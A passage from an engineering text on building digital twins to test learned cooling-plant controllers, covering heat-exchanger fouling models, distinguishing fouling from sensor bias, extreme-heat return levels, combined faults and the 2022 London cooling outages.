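Another approach is to give the controller a memory. The policy in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on many varied buildings and uses its recent history to infer properties that it can't measure directly. A developer could vary the sensor errors during training in the same way, and the policy might learn to recognise a bias from the plant's response. This would only work if a biased sensor produced a different history from a healthy one, and the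 fully shared error in the table above produces the same history.

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) keeps the controller fixed and calculates how large the errors in its observations can become before its expected performance falls below a chosen threshold. In the example plant, the corresponding limits for a supply sensor that reads low are the 2 K and 0.5 K worked out earlier for the two targets. Engineers can compare these limits with the errors found at past calibrations. If those errors reached 3 K, the bias could make the controller miss both targets.

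## Modelling heat-exchanger fouling

Unlike a sensor fault, fouling changes the plant itself, and it develops over weeks or years, far longer than most episodes. To reproduce this, a twin needs a variable for the deposit and an equation for its growth, both of which the Frontier model described earlier lacks.

### What collects on the surface

Surveys have found deposit problems in more than 90% of industrial heat exchangers, according to *Towards a Common Taxonomy for Heat Exchanger Fouling* (Augustin, Melo and Wilson, 2024). The paper distinguishes five kinds of deposit by how each forms.

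| Deposit | How it forms | Typical setting |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Dissolved minerals crystallise on the surface | Hard water on a warm surface |
| Particles | Suspended dirt, rust or sand settles and sticks | Water from open cooling towers |
| Biological growth | Microorganisms attach and multiply in a slime | Lukewarm, poorly treated water |
| Corrosion products | The metal of the exchanger itself reacts | Water with the wrong chemistry |
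| Reaction products, including coke | Substances in the fluid react near a hot wall | Crude oil in refineries |

Several kinds of fouling often occur together, since slime can start corrosion underneath it. Coking needs temperatures far above those in a cooling plant, but it led to one of the most widely used models of fouling growth.

A deposit obstructs heat and also narrows and roughens the channels, so the pump needs more pressure to maintain the same flow. For a given thermal resistance, the extra pressure depends on the material. The thermal resistance of an even layer is its thickness divided by its conductivity. Hard scale conducts roughly 2 W/mK and slime about 0.6 W/mK, so 0.3 mm of scale has the same resistance as 0.09 mm of slime, 1.5×10⁻⁴ m²K/W. At constant flow, the pressure drop rises roughly with the inverse cube of the gap between the plates. If the clean gap is 3 mm and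 the deposit coats both walls, the scale nearly doubles the pressure drop, while the slime adds about 20%. A twin that models only the heat transfer omits this increase and any loss of flow that occurs because the pump can't supply the extra pressure.

### Worked case: an exchanger that loses three-eighths of its UA

In the example plant, the pumps hold both flows constant, so only the heat transfer changes. The fouling resistance R_f adds to the resistance of the clean exchanger:

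$$\frac{1}{U} = \frac{1}{U_{\text{clean}}} + R_f .$$

The exchanger has 100 m² of surface and a clean UA of 400 kW/K, so U_clean is 4,000 W/m²K, equivalent to a resistance of 2.5×10⁻⁴ m²K/W. A deposit with R_f = 1.5×10⁻⁴ m²K/W raises the total resistance to 4.0×10⁻⁴ m²K/W, which cuts U to 2,500 W/m²K and UA to 250 kW/K.

Engineers often express the same loss as a fall in effectiveness, ε, which is the heat an exchanger transfers divided by the most it could transfer with the same flows and inlet temperatures. For counterflow streams with equal heat capacity rates C,

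$$\varepsilon = \frac{\text{NTU}}{1+\text{NTU}},\qquad \text{NTU} = \frac{UA}{C}.$$

The number of transfer units (NTU) falls from 4 to 2.5, so the effectiveness ε falls from 0.80 to 0.71. Moving 1,000 kW then requires a temperature difference of 14 K between the two incoming streams, up from 12.5 K. The server water still returns at 41 °C, so the facility water must enter at 27.0 °C instead of 28.5 °C.

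At full load, each square metre of this plant's heat exchanger transfers 10 kW, so every 1.0×10⁻⁴ m²·K/W of fouling resistance requires water 1 K colder. The last column of the table assumes that the facility loop can't deliver water below 27 °C.

| R_f (10⁻⁴ m²K/W) | UA (kW/K) | ε | Facility water needed for a 31 °C supply | Actual supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0.80 | 28.5 °C | 31 °C |
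| 0.5 | 333 | 0.77 | 28.0 °C | 31 °C |
| 1.0 | 286 | 0.74 | 27.5 °C | 31 °C |
| 1.5 | 250 | 0.71 | 27.0 °C | 31 °C |
| 2.0 | 222 | 0.69 | 26.5 °C | 31.5 °C |
| 3.5 | 167 | 0.63 | 25.0 °C | 33 °C |

The supply temperature stays normal until the exchanger has lost three-eighths of its UA and the facility water can't get any colder. After that, the supply warms by 1 K for every further 1.0×10⁻⁴ m²·K/W of fouling resistance. Fouling lowers the facility water temperature before then, but so does a higher load. A clean exchanger carrying 1,600 kW would also need 27 °C water.

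The worked case is severe but realistic. Designers usually give an exchanger more surface than it needs when clean, by 10% to 67% in the studies that Augustin and colleagues cite. Making up for a fall in UA from 400 to 250 kW/K would take 60% more surface, which is near the top of that range.

### How deposits grow

The simplest growth law is linear. R_f rises by the same amount every day if material arrives at a constant rate, none of it comes off, and its properties stay the same.

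The falling-rate law goes back to McCabe and Robinson, who published it in 1924 for evaporators. Field (1969) sets out their reasoning in a review of the early literature. They assumed that the scale grows in proportion to the water evaporated, and therefore to the heat transferred, while the temperature difference stays constant. As the total resistance R_T rises, less heat passes and less scale forms, so the growth rate is proportional to 1/R_T. Integrating gives

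$$R_T^2 = R_0^2 + Bt,$$

where R_0 is the clean resistance and B is a constant. The deposit never stops growing, but each further increase takes longer.

Kern and Seaton (1959) had seen fouling level off in practice, and they explained it as a balance between deposition and removal. According to Field, they assumed a constant flow and a constant rate of deposition, with the moving fluid shearing dirt off at random planes of weakness. A thicker layer has more such planes, so the removal rate is proportional to both the shear stress and the thickness. In terms of resistance,

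$$\frac{dR_f}{dt} = \varphi - kR_f, \qquad R_f(t) = R^{*}\left(1-e^{-t/t_c}\right),$$

where φ is the deposition rate and k is the removal coefficient, which grows with the shear stress. The resistance approaches an asymptote R* = φ/k with a time constant t_c = 1/k.

A short record makes it hard to choose between these laws. In the table, all three have the same initial rate, with R* = 2×10⁻⁴ m²K/W and t_c = 90 days for the asymptotic law.

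| Growth law | R_f after 30 days (10⁻⁴) | After 90 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.67 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| Falling rate | 0.60 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| Asymptotic | 0.57 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

After a month the laws differ by at most 0.1×10⁻⁴, or 0.1 K of water temperature, too little for ordinary plant thermometers to detect, but after a year they differ by a factor of four. Calibrating the twin on one month of data therefore barely constrains its predictions for the following summer.

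The choice of fouling model also depends on the controller. In McCabe and Robinson's model, scale growth slows because the heat flow drops as the scale thickens. In the example plant, the controller keeps the heat flow at 1,000 kW by lowering the facility water temperature. If scale still formed in proportion to the heat transferred, its thermal resistance would grow linearly with time.

Experiments only partly support the asymptotic law. Field describes four tests by Hasson (1962), who deposited scale from mains water in a steam-heated exchanger. The results followed Kern and Seaton's curve after an initial deviation. But the scale's surface temperature never settled, although a constant deposition rate implies it should. McCabe and Robinson's law, which Hasson adapted to these conditions, fitted the three slower flows but not the fastest.

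Augustin and colleagues describe an induction phase at the start of some real fouling curves, when the thermal resistance hardly changes, or even appears to fall, because the first rough deposits increase turbulence and improve heat transfer. An engineer who calibrates the "clean" exchanger during this phase will set U_clean too high.

### The threshold model for crude oil

In refineries, temperature has such a strong effect on fouling that the growth equation has to include it. Ebert and Panchal proposed a suitable model in *Analysis of Exxon crude-oil-slip stream coking data*, presented in 1995. They reanalysed Exxon's coking experiments, which had used higher heat fluxes than industry normally does. Their equation sets deposition against a suppression term:

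$$\frac{dR_f}{dt} = a\,\mathrm{Re}^{\,b}\exp\!\left(-\frac{E}{R_g T}\right) - c\,\tau_w .$$

Here Re is the Reynolds number, which indicates how turbulent the flow is, T is the absolute temperature of the fluid film at the wall, R_g is the gas constant and τ_w is the shear stress at the wall. The constants a, b, c and the activation energy E come from fitting data. With their value of E, 68 kJ/mol, warming the film from 250 °C to 260 °C speeds up deposition by about a third. Setting the growth rate to zero gives the threshold, the combinations of temperature and shear at which no deposit should form.

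The Ebert-Panchal model is useful, but it rests on less evidence than its wide use suggests. Wilson, Ishiyama and Polley, in *Twenty years of Ebert and Panchal*, note that the model has four constants to fit, while an experimenter can vary only the flow and two temperatures. The fitted thresholds differ markedly between crude oils. Ebert and Panchal designed the equation for the first stage of fouling, but engineers now use it to predict the growth of established layers, and few people question this.

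Researchers have also disputed whether the suppression term represents removal of a deposit or only prevention. Wilson and colleagues knew of no systematic study showing that flow removes an established crude-oil deposit. However, Yang, O'Meara and Crittenden (2021), in *Determination of Crude Oil Fouling Thresholds*, report negative fouling rates at low surface temperature and high shear once enough deposit had built up. These rates suggest removal but don't prove it, because thermal resistance can also fall as a deposit ages and conducts heat better. If flow only prevents new deposits, a twin should not show a fouled exchanger getting cleaner when the pumps run harder.

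A model of a cooling plant can use the form of this equation but not its constants. In the refinery exchangers that Joshi (2024) describes, crude oil below about 150 °C caused very little fouling, and the example plant's hottest water is at 41 °C. Design handbook values are not a safe substitute. The best-known set, from the Tubular Exchanger Manufacturers Association (TEMA), is based on operational and anecdotal evidence, according to the review *Heat Transfer Fouling*. Each handbook value is also a single number for sizing an exchanger and doesn't indicate how quickly fouling reaches that level.

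### Blockage, shedding and cleaning

Smooth growth laws leave out sudden changes, which a twin can add as jumps. If an event removes a share s of the deposit, then

$$R_f^{\text{after}} = (1-s)\,R_f^{\text{before}} .$$

Shedding happens when a weak or overgrown layer breaks away. Slimes shed regularly, which gives R_f a sawtooth curve. Cleaning follows the same equation with a larger s, but s isn't necessarily 1. In a laboratory test with three cleanings, discussed below, the exchanger regained 15%, 81% and 52% of its lost effectiveness.

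Cleaning also changes the plant abruptly after the controller has adapted to fouling. If the exchanger in the worked case goes back into service clean and the facility water is still at 27.0 °C, the servers receive water at 29.5 °C. Feedback soon corrects this, but a learned controller that infers the exchanger's condition from past data may take longer. In a plant with a minimum water temperature, the water could fall below it.

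A blockage removes part of the heat-transfer surface all at once. Augustin and colleagues point out that in an exchanger with many parallel channels, some may lose all flow while the flow in the others speeds up. If debris blocks a fifth of the channels in the example plant, UA drops to about 320 kW/K, and the controller needs facility water at 27.9 °C. A gradual deposit with R_f = 0.6×10⁻⁴ would have the same thermal effect. But if the total flow stays the same, the blockage also raises the pressure drop by more than half, because the water passes through only four-fifths of the channels. A twin that models the blockage only by changing R_f would not reproduce this rise.

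The twin can schedule cleanings from the maintenance plan and draw blockages and shedding at random, using the onset rates in the fault list. Training a policy only on slow fouling may never expose it to changes in the exchanger's condition that happen within an hour. The marine reactor study instead tested a heat-exchanger fault that appeared in a single step.

### The timescale trap

With an asymptote of 2×10⁻⁴ m²K/W and a time constant of three months, a 30-day episode that starts with a clean exchanger ends at

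$$R_f(30) = 2\times10^{-4}\left(1-e^{-30/90}\right) = 0.57\times10^{-4}.$$

The twin's fouling model is correct and switched on, but the exchanger never becomes seriously fouled. In the heatwave example, where the facility water can't go below 29.5 °C, the servers' supply temperature passes 33 °C once R_f exceeds 1.0×10⁻⁴. The deposit takes 62 days to reach that level, so no 30-day episode can show the violation.

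The real plant operates mostly in the part of the curve that the twin leaves out. If the operators clean the exchanger thoroughly once a year, R_f is above 1.0×10⁻⁴ for 83% of the year and averages 1.5×10⁻⁴, the value in the worked case. In the 30-day episodes it averages 0.3×10⁻⁴.

Speeding up the fouling to fit it into an episode would create a different error. The controller would train on an exchanger that deteriorates twelve times too fast, and a policy with memory could learn to recognise fouling by that speed.

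A better solution is to start each episode at a sampled fouling level. The simplest way is to draw the time since the last cleaning at random between zero and the cleaning interval, then calculate R_f from the growth law. R*, t_c and the residue left by the last cleaning are not known exactly, so they can be drawn at random too. If the plant has its own history of estimated fouling, sampling from that is better still.

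The fouling level should be drawn according to the date and the plant's cleaning schedule. If the operators clean every April, the deposit has grown for about 105 days by mid-July and reached 1.4×10⁻⁴. If they clean every October, it has reached 1.9×10⁻⁴. A twin that draws the date and the fouling level independently will not distinguish between these plants and will produce the wrong level of fouling in summer.

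### How the controller changes the fouling rate

The controller partly determines the flows and temperatures in the growth equations. So if a twin replays a fouling curve recorded under the old controller, it simulates a deposit that the new controller's decisions would not have produced.

Suppose the learned controller could also set the facility flow and reduced it by 20% to save pumping energy. In turbulent flow the shear stress varies roughly with the square of the speed, so it falls by about 36%. Under Kern and Seaton's law, with the deposition rate unchanged, the asymptote rises from 2.0×10⁻⁴ to 3.1×10⁻⁴, and the time constant lengthens from 90 to 141 days.

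| Facility flow | R_f after 30 days (10⁻⁴) | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.57 | 2.0 |
| 20% lower | 0.60 | 2.9 |

The two policies look almost identical after a month, but after a year the lower flow requires water 0.9 K colder at full load, on top of its immediate effect on heat transfer. The energy saving comes at once and this penalty comes months later, so a short episode rewards the lower flow without penalising it. Longer episodes alone may not change this, because with five-minute steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty one day away counts for only 6% of its value, and one a month away for practically nothing.

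The size of the effect depends on the type of deposit. Field analysed mineral scale in a tube with a constant wall temperature and found that the time to reach a given resistance varies with the 0.8 power of the flow. Reducing the flow by 20% would then shorten that time by only 16%. For suspended dirt, the chapter *Fouling of heat transfer surfaces* lists particle concentration, flow velocity, surface temperature and heat flux as influences. An engineer therefore needs to know which deposit the plant has before modelling how the controller affects its growth.

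When a controller changes temperatures to compensate for fouling, it can slow further fouling or speed it up. Common scales such as calcium carbonate are less soluble in warmer water, so a controller that saves chiller energy by running the facility loop warmer may encourage scaling. As the exchanger fouls, the controller lowers the facility water temperature again, which slows the scaling. The opposite can happen in an exchanger that heats a product. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues, 2025) studies an example in which the controller responds to fouling by raising the temperature of the hot stream. If the deposit forms faster on hotter surfaces, this causes more fouling.

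Engineers can include these effects without simulating every minute of a year by using two kinds of run. A long, coarse run simulates one day with R_f fixed, averages the flows and temperatures that the controller chose, and uses the averages to advance the deposit by a week. Repeating this over several simulated years gives the fouling levels that result from that controller's choices. Short, detailed episodes then start from those levels. As with the fault screen, engineers have to repeat the long run after retraining the controller.

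### Telling fouling from a biased sensor

The plant can't measure R_f directly and has to work it out from temperatures and the heat load Q:

$$R_f = \frac{A\,(T_{\text{supply}}-T_{\text{facility}})}{Q} - \frac{1}{U_{\text{clean}}} .$$

At full load in the example plant, an error of 1 K in either temperature changes the estimate by 1.0×10⁻⁴, half the asymptote.

The table compares the fouled exchanger with a clean one whose sensors read 1.5 K high. Feedback makes the two harder to distinguish, because the controller holds the supply reading at 31 °C in both cases.

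| | Fouled, accurate sensors | Clean, supply sensor high | Clean, both server-side sensors high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply reading | 31 °C | 31 °C | 31 °C |
| Facility water in | 27 °C | 27 °C | 27 °C |
| Facility water out | 37 °C | 37 °C | 37 °C |
| Return reading | 41 °C | 39.5 °C | 41 °C |
| True supply | 31 °C | 29.5 °C | 29.5 °C |
| Apparent R_f | 1.5×10⁻⁴ | 1.5×10⁻⁴ | 1.5×10⁻⁴ |

If only the supply sensor is wrong, the return reading reveals the error, because the server side then appears to carry 850 kW and the facility side 1,000 kW. If both server-side sensors share the error, all four readings match those of the fouled plant, and the operators would pay for cleaning the exchanger doesn't need. The opposite error, a supply sensor that reads low, is more dangerous because it can conceal real fouling, as in the earlier case where the facility temperatures looked healthy.

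A change in load can distinguish fouling from sensor bias. With constant flows, the temperature difference that fouling adds is proportional to the heat passing through the deposit, while a bias stays the same. At 500 kW, the fouled exchanger would show a difference of 2.0 K between supply and facility water, and the clean one with biased sensors would show 2.75 K. Plotting the difference against the load over a few days therefore gives 1/UA as the slope and the bias as the intercept. This works less well in a data hall that always runs at nearly full load.

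Pressure drop is another independent sign of fouling, because a biased thermometer doesn't affect it. *Consider Thermal and Hydraulic Impacts of Fouling in Crude Preheat Exchanger Design* reports that engineers used temperatures together with pressures, where available, from seven refinery preheat trains to estimate the constants in Ebert and Panchal's model. A thin layer of slime can still be hard to detect from pressure drop, since it insulates well but barely restricts flow.

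Anantharaman and colleagues prove that the heat-transfer coefficient, U(t), remains measurable while a simple proportional controller of unknown strength compensates for fouling. Their method needs the inlet and outlet temperatures of both streams, along with known flows, surface area and fluid properties. They then trained a neural network inside the exchanger's energy equations, so that it had to learn only U(t). It recovered the coefficient well in simulation, using data from 30 runs of 50 minutes each. However, the proof assumes that the outlet temperatures are accurate, so it offers no way to distinguish fouling from a calibration error.

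A test of an estimator in the twin should therefore include all the columns of the table above.

### Fouling twins on real equipment

The clearest published error figures come from a laboratory rig at City, University of London, described in *Design and implementation of a self-cleaning heat exchanger using a digital twin* (Brooks, Yasin and colleagues, 2021). The rig used mains water to cool a hot mixture of malt extract and water. A simulation predicted the outlet temperatures of a clean exchanger and compared them with the measured ones. If the two differed by more than 5 °C in most of six readings over ten minutes, the program reversed the flow and flushed the tubes for five minutes.

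Real fouling would have taken months to build up, so the team imitated it by pouring malt syrup into the tubes and drying it with a hair dryer. The twin detected the deposit in all three tests. With a clean exchanger, the twin's predictions were within 2 °C of the measurements, and the uncertainty in effectiveness was ±0.05.

| Test | ε when clean | Loss of ε from the syrup | Gain in ε from flushing | Share of loss recovered |
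|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 52% |

These deposits cut the effectiveness by about half or more, which made them easy to detect. The fouling in the worked case lowers ε by only 0.09, less than twice the rig's uncertainty, and shifts the facility water by 1.5 K, which would never reach a 5 °C threshold. Even the recovery in test 1, a gain of 0.06, is barely larger than the uncertainty. Brooks and colleagues waited ten minutes because a brief deviation might be a sensor error, but a lasting sensor bias of more than 5 °C would still trigger an unnecessary cleaning. The rig also had a pressure sensor, which they did not use to detect fouling.

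A larger trial took place at a working power plant in Västerås, Sweden, where a 150 MW boiler burns mostly waste wood. In *A complete Cognitive Twin for Engineering pilot*, Liukkonen, Ikonen and colleagues (2023) estimated each exchanger's heat-transfer coefficient while the boiler ran and compared it with an estimate for a clean exchanger at the same load. Among other tools, they used an ensemble Kalman filter, which runs many copies of a model and shifts them towards each new measurement according to how uncertain the model and the measurement are. The results helped show when to clean the surfaces with steam jets. The team also tried a method that doesn't depend on temperatures, measuring the exchanger's vibration through steel rods, because deposits change how the tubes vibrate.

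Liukkonen and colleagues call the results promising and report improved operation. The boiler's manufacturer led the work, and the reported improvements are differences in the plant's operation before and after the change. Some of the difference could have other causes, because waste wood is such a variable fuel. Improved operation is also only indirect evidence that the fouling estimate is accurate. A direct check would require comparing the estimate with deposits found during inspections.

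The newest example shows how uncertain long forecasts can be. *Digital twin-based hybrid framework for steam generator clogging prognostics* (Jaber, Remy and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin that the French utility EDF is building of the steam generators in its nuclear plants, where iron oxide slowly clogs the holes in the plates that support the tubes. Inspectors can see the clogging only during shutdowns, with a camera, and usually only on the top plate. A physical model therefore simulates the deposits over 40 to 60 years, including chemical cleanings and changes in water chemistry.

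The team drew the model's uncertain inputs from ranges suggested by experts and ran it many times. The resulting curves varied so widely that the team called its first forecast of when clogging would pass a given threshold "highly non-informative". They narrowed the forecast by Bayesian updating, which gives more weight to inputs whose predictions agree with the inspections. One run of the full model takes about five hours, so they used a fast statistical approximation for the repeated calculations. The approximation closely reproduces the full model's results, but this doesn't show that either one predicts the deposits in a real steam generator.

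The example plant has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If the time constant is 90 days but the asymptote could be anywhere from 1.2×10⁻⁴ to 3.0×10⁻⁴, the exchanger could take from 36 to 161 days to reach 1.0×10⁻⁴. If the engineers used only the central estimate, every simulated exchanger would reach that level after 62 days. They should sample the whole range when they choose starting levels, and narrow it as inspections and cleanings reveal how much deposit there was.

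## Modelling extreme conditions and combinations of faults

In the worked case, a fouled exchanger did no harm until the facility loop could no longer supply colder water. That point depends on the weather, the heat load, and the supply of electricity and water, so a twin has to reproduce the extremes of each, alone and together with faults.

### Conditions at the edge of the operating envelope

Hot weather is harder on a cooling plant when the air is humid. A cooling tower works by evaporating part of its water, and it can't cool the rest below the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature evaporation can reach in the outside air. In humid air, the wet-bulb temperature is close to the ordinary air temperature. For the example plant, assume that on the hottest days, with the chillers already at full output, the coldest facility water is 5 K warmer than the wet-bulb temperature. Chillers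 also lose capacity as the air warms, and they shut down if their refrigerant pressure climbs too high. A gradual rise in outdoor temperature can therefore cause a sudden loss of cooling, which a twin will miss if it models only a smooth decline in capacity.

In freezing weather, cold water is plentiful, but ice can block or damage the towers. Operators drain idle towers or switch them to a winter mode, and the changeover can go wrong. The twin needs to model both modes, the rule for switching between them, and the mistakes people make when they switch.

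Sudden load steps matter most in halls full of AI hardware, where thousands of processors can start work together. With the facility water unchanged, the clean exchanger in the example plant can absorb a sudden increase of 800 kW before the supply reaches its limit, as calculated earlier. An exchanger fouled to 250 kW/K can absorb only 500 kW. The loop takes several minutes to warm up, so a working controller usually has time to request colder water.

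A power failure leaves much less time because batteries usually keep the servers running while the pumps stop. If the facility pump in the example plant stops at full load, all 1,000 kW goes into a loop with a thermal mass of 20 MJ/K, which warms by 0.05 K per second and reaches the limit in 40 seconds. A controller that acts every five minutes can't prevent this. Restarting is also hazardous, because chillers need water flow before they can run, and control programs may come back with default settings or old readings. A learned controller that relies on recent history also restarts with that history missing or out of date, so the twin should restart the controller as well as the plant.

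Towers also need make-up water to replace what evaporates. Removing 1,000 kW by evaporation alone takes about 1.5 cubic metres an hour, so a basin holding 10 cubic metres would last less than seven hours without make-up water. Operators can make the water last longer if they stop discharging mineral-rich water from the basin, but the minerals then concentrate and scale forms faster. Water restrictions are more likely during hot, dry spells, when the plant evaporates the most.

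### What a typical weather year leaves out

Building simulations usually run on a typical meteorological year. Compilers build one from a long weather record by choosing, for each calendar month, the real month closest to the long-term pattern, then joining the twelve together. This works well for estimating annual energy use, but it excludes extreme months such as a record-breaking July, and simulating more years with the same file doesn't add them.

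Outdoor temperatures can exceed the design temperatures that engineers use to size equipment. *Assessment of HVAC system operational fault impacts and multiple faults interactions* (Zhong, Calautit and Wu, 2022) simulates an office building in London with a summer design temperature of 28.3 °C. The outdoor air exceeds that temperature in 0.4% of hours, about 35 hours a year, and it reached 40 °C in London on 19 July 2022.

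Running the twin on the whole weather record is better than using a typical year, but a 30-year record has a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of containing no once-in-50-years heatwave. Engineers have to estimate how hot such a heatwave would be.

### Peaks over threshold

The usual method starts with a threshold u that only extreme weather exceeds. The analyst records the peak of each separate heatwave above u, because counting every hot hour would treat one three-day heatwave as dozens of independent events. For a high enough threshold, the amounts by which the peaks exceed it approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

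$$P(X>u+y \mid X>u) = \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here X is the peak temperature, y is the excess over the threshold, and σ sets the typical size of an excess. The shape parameter ξ determines how the tail ends. If ξ is negative, there is a highest possible temperature, and if it is zero or positive, there isn't. The m-year return level, which heatwaves exceed once in m years on average, is

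$$x_m = u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[(\lambda m)^{\xi}-1\right],$$

where λ is the average number of heatwaves per year. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes u + σ ln(λm).

For the example plant the relevant quantity is the wet-bulb temperature. Suppose the threshold is 22 °C, heatwaves exceed it twice a year, and the fit gives σ = 0.8 K and ξ = −0.1. The 50-year return level is then

$$x_{50} = 22+\frac{0.8}{-0.1}\left[100^{-0.1}-1\right] = 22+8\times0.369 \approx 25.0\ \text{°C}.$$

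At that wet-bulb temperature, the facility loop can't deliver water below 30 °C.

This estimate is uncertain because thirty years of data would provide about 60 peaks. The standard error of ξ would be about 0.12, too large to distinguish ξ = −0.1 from ξ = 0. With ξ = 0, the return level is 25.7 °C. The facility water can then be no colder than 30.7 °C, and even a clean exchanger supplies the servers with water at 33.2 °C, above the limit. A careful test would therefore use the upper end of the range as well as the central estimate.

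The method also assumes that the climate stays the same. If peaks are now 1 K higher than they were in the record, a 25 °C heatwave comes about once in nine years instead of once in 50. The new 50-year level is 26 °C, which again takes the clean plant over its limit. Engineers can let the parameters change with time or with global temperature, and calculate the return level for the years when the controller will run. This adds parameters to a fit that already has too little data, so they should test several assumptions about warming.

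A weather file for the 2050s doesn't necessarily include extreme conditions. The future files used by Zhong and colleagues are median projections under a medium-emissions scenario. They describe a warmer typical year, which is useful for energy planning, but a plant could pass a test on them and still fail in a present-day heatwave.

A return level is a single number, but the twin needs weather for every hour. A simple approach is to raise the temperatures of a recorded heatwave until its peak matches the return level. The engineers should also vary the heatwave's length, because the plant cannot recover when several nights in a row are hot.

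### Three conditions that each pass alone

This example combines the 50-year heatwave with the two faults from the previous sections, an exchanger fouled from 400 to 250 kW/K and a supply sensor that reads 1.5 K low. The heatwave is slightly hotter than the one used earlier, with facility water no colder than 30 °C. The load is 1,000 kW throughout, and the controller's setpoint for the sensor reading is 31 °C.

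| Conditions | Facility water in | True supply | Supply reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 °C | 31.0 °C | 31.0 °C | Passes |
| Heatwave | 30.0 °C | 32.5 °C | 32.5 °C | Passes |
| Fouling | 27.0 °C | 31.0 °C | 31.0 °C | Passes |
| Low-reading sensor | 30.0 °C | 32.5 °C | 31.0 °C | Passes |
| Heatwave and fouling | 30.0 °C | 34.0 °C | 34.0 °C | Violation, alarm sounds |
| Heatwave and sensor | 30.0 °C | 32.5 °C | 31.0 °C | Passes |
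| Fouling and sensor | 28.5 °C | 32.5 °C | 31.0 °C | Passes |
| All three | 30.0 °C | 34.0 °C | 32.5 °C | Violation, alarm silent |

The controller passes the tests of each condition alone and of two of the three pairs. The most dangerous outcome, a violation that the alarm misses because the sensor is biased, appears only in the test that combines all three conditions.

Adding the single effects gives a poor estimate of the combined effect. Fouling alone does not raise the supply temperature and the heatwave alone raises it by 1.5 K, but together they raise it by 3 K. The heatwave and the sensor fault each raise it by 1.5 K, but together they raise it by only 1.5 K, because the biased controller's setpoint was already 30 °C.

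Fouling also means that a milder heatwave is enough to exceed the limit. A clean exchanger exceeds it when the facility water can't go below 30.5 °C, which corresponds to a wet-bulb temperature of 25.5 °C. In the fitted distribution, that temperature occurs about once in 160 years. A fouled exchanger reaches the limit at a wet-bulb temperature of 24 °C, which occurs about once in nine years. Thirty years of data are far too few to support the 160-year estimate, but the large gap between the two frequencies would remain under most reasonable fits.

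Published simulations show the same kind of interaction. Zhong and colleagues simulated 25 single faults and 19 pairs in a three-storey office. A temperature sensor after the cooling coil that read 2 °C high increased the gas used for heating by 71%, and a fan stuck at full speed reduced it by 23%. Together, the two faults raised gas use by 135 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. The sensor fault made the system overcool the air, the fan moved far more of that air, and the heating coil had to reheat it.

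The effects of other pairs of faults partly cancelled. A fan stuck at minimum speed raised gas use by 104%, and an outdoor-air damper stuck open raised it by 230%. Together they raised it by 167 points less than the sum of the two, because the slow fan drew in little cold air. With the 2050s weather, the first interaction grew from 135 to 164 points and this one from 167 to 213. The ranking of the faults changed much less, so a fault list drawn up today may remain useful even after the predicted effects are out of date.

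This is good evidence that analysts can't add up single-fault results to predict the effect of combined faults, at least in a simulated building. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the study measured energy and comfort, and because the team had no measurements from a real building and checked the model against published results from another simulation instead.

*Fault Injection with Multiple Fault Patterns for Experimental Evaluation of Demand-Controlled Ventilation*, the University of Siegen study described earlier, found that a faulty carbon dioxide sensor and a faulty heater together raised energy use by more than 70%. It compares each combination of faults with a healthy system, so its results do not separate the effect of the interaction from the effect of each fault alone. Its main contribution is software that can inject several faults in one run. The study covers 14 fault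 cases in five scenarios, all simulated. It allows fault rates to depend on the season or month but treats the faults as independent.

### How dependence changes the count

Independence is convenient because it lets engineers multiply probabilities, but for heatwaves and fouling it is probably wrong. The chance of two conditions A and B occurring together is

$$P(A\cap B) = P(A)\,P(B\mid A),$$

and only for independent conditions can P(B) replace P(B | A), the probability of B when A is present.

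Suppose the example plant's two heatwaves a year each stay above the threshold for about four and a half hours, together 0.1% of all hours, and the exchanger is heavily fouled 5% of the time. If the two conditions are independent, they occur together for 8,760 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.4 hours a year. But heavy fouling may be more likely during heatwaves, because the operators may clean the exchanger every autumn, leaving the deposit thick by summer, and warm water may encourage biological growth. If the exchanger is heavily fouled in 30% of heatwave hours, the two conditions coincide for 2.6 hours a year, six times as long, even though the total hours of each are unchanged.

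These are hours of coincidence and not of violation, because the fouled plant can still get through a milder heatwave.

Annual averages can also obscure how the hours are distributed across years. Fouling lasts for months, so "30% of heatwave hours" might mean the exchanger is fouled throughout the summer in three years out of ten. The plant would then spend nearly nine hours in the dangerous combination in each of those years and none in the others. A test based on one summer's cleaning record may well include no such hours.

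The 30% is difficult to estimate because ten years of records would contain only about 20 heatwaves. If the exchanger was heavily fouled in six of them, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 15% to 50%, which gives 1.3 to 4.5 hours a year. Simulating the cause is therefore often better than estimating the correlation. Matching the deposit to the date and the cleaning schedule, as recommended for fouling, produces much of the correlation.

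### What coincided in real outages

Operators' reports on cooling outages show which conditions have occurred together. None of the reports below mentions a learned controller, so they are evidence about which conditions a twin should include, but not about how such a controller would respond. They also can't be used to estimate failure rates, because operators mostly publish reports on outages that customers noticed.

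Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022) attributes an outage in London on 19 July 2022 to the simultaneous failure of multiple redundant cooling systems combined with extraordinarily high outside temperatures. About three and a half hours after the first alert, engineers switched off the servers in the affected building to prevent damage, and the cooling was back about four hours later.

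Google Cloud doesn't say why the redundant systems failed together. Identical chillers have the same temperature limits, so heat that stops one can also stop its spare, but nothing in the account confirms that this happened.

The engineers also shut down some customers' virtual machines early in the incident, partly to reduce the heat load. In an emergency, then, the load can depend on the temperature. A twin that replays a recorded load would omit this dependence and could make an emergency look worse than it would be, unless the twin also models the shutdown procedure.

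The same heat also led Oracle to shut down services, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and Oracle suffer outages in UK from record-breaking heatwave* (2022), which gives the day's highest temperature in England as 40.3 °C. Two London hospitals lost both of their data centres to the heat, though the centres were meant to back each other up. If each site failed on one day in ten years, independently of the other, both would fail on the same day about once in 36,500 years.

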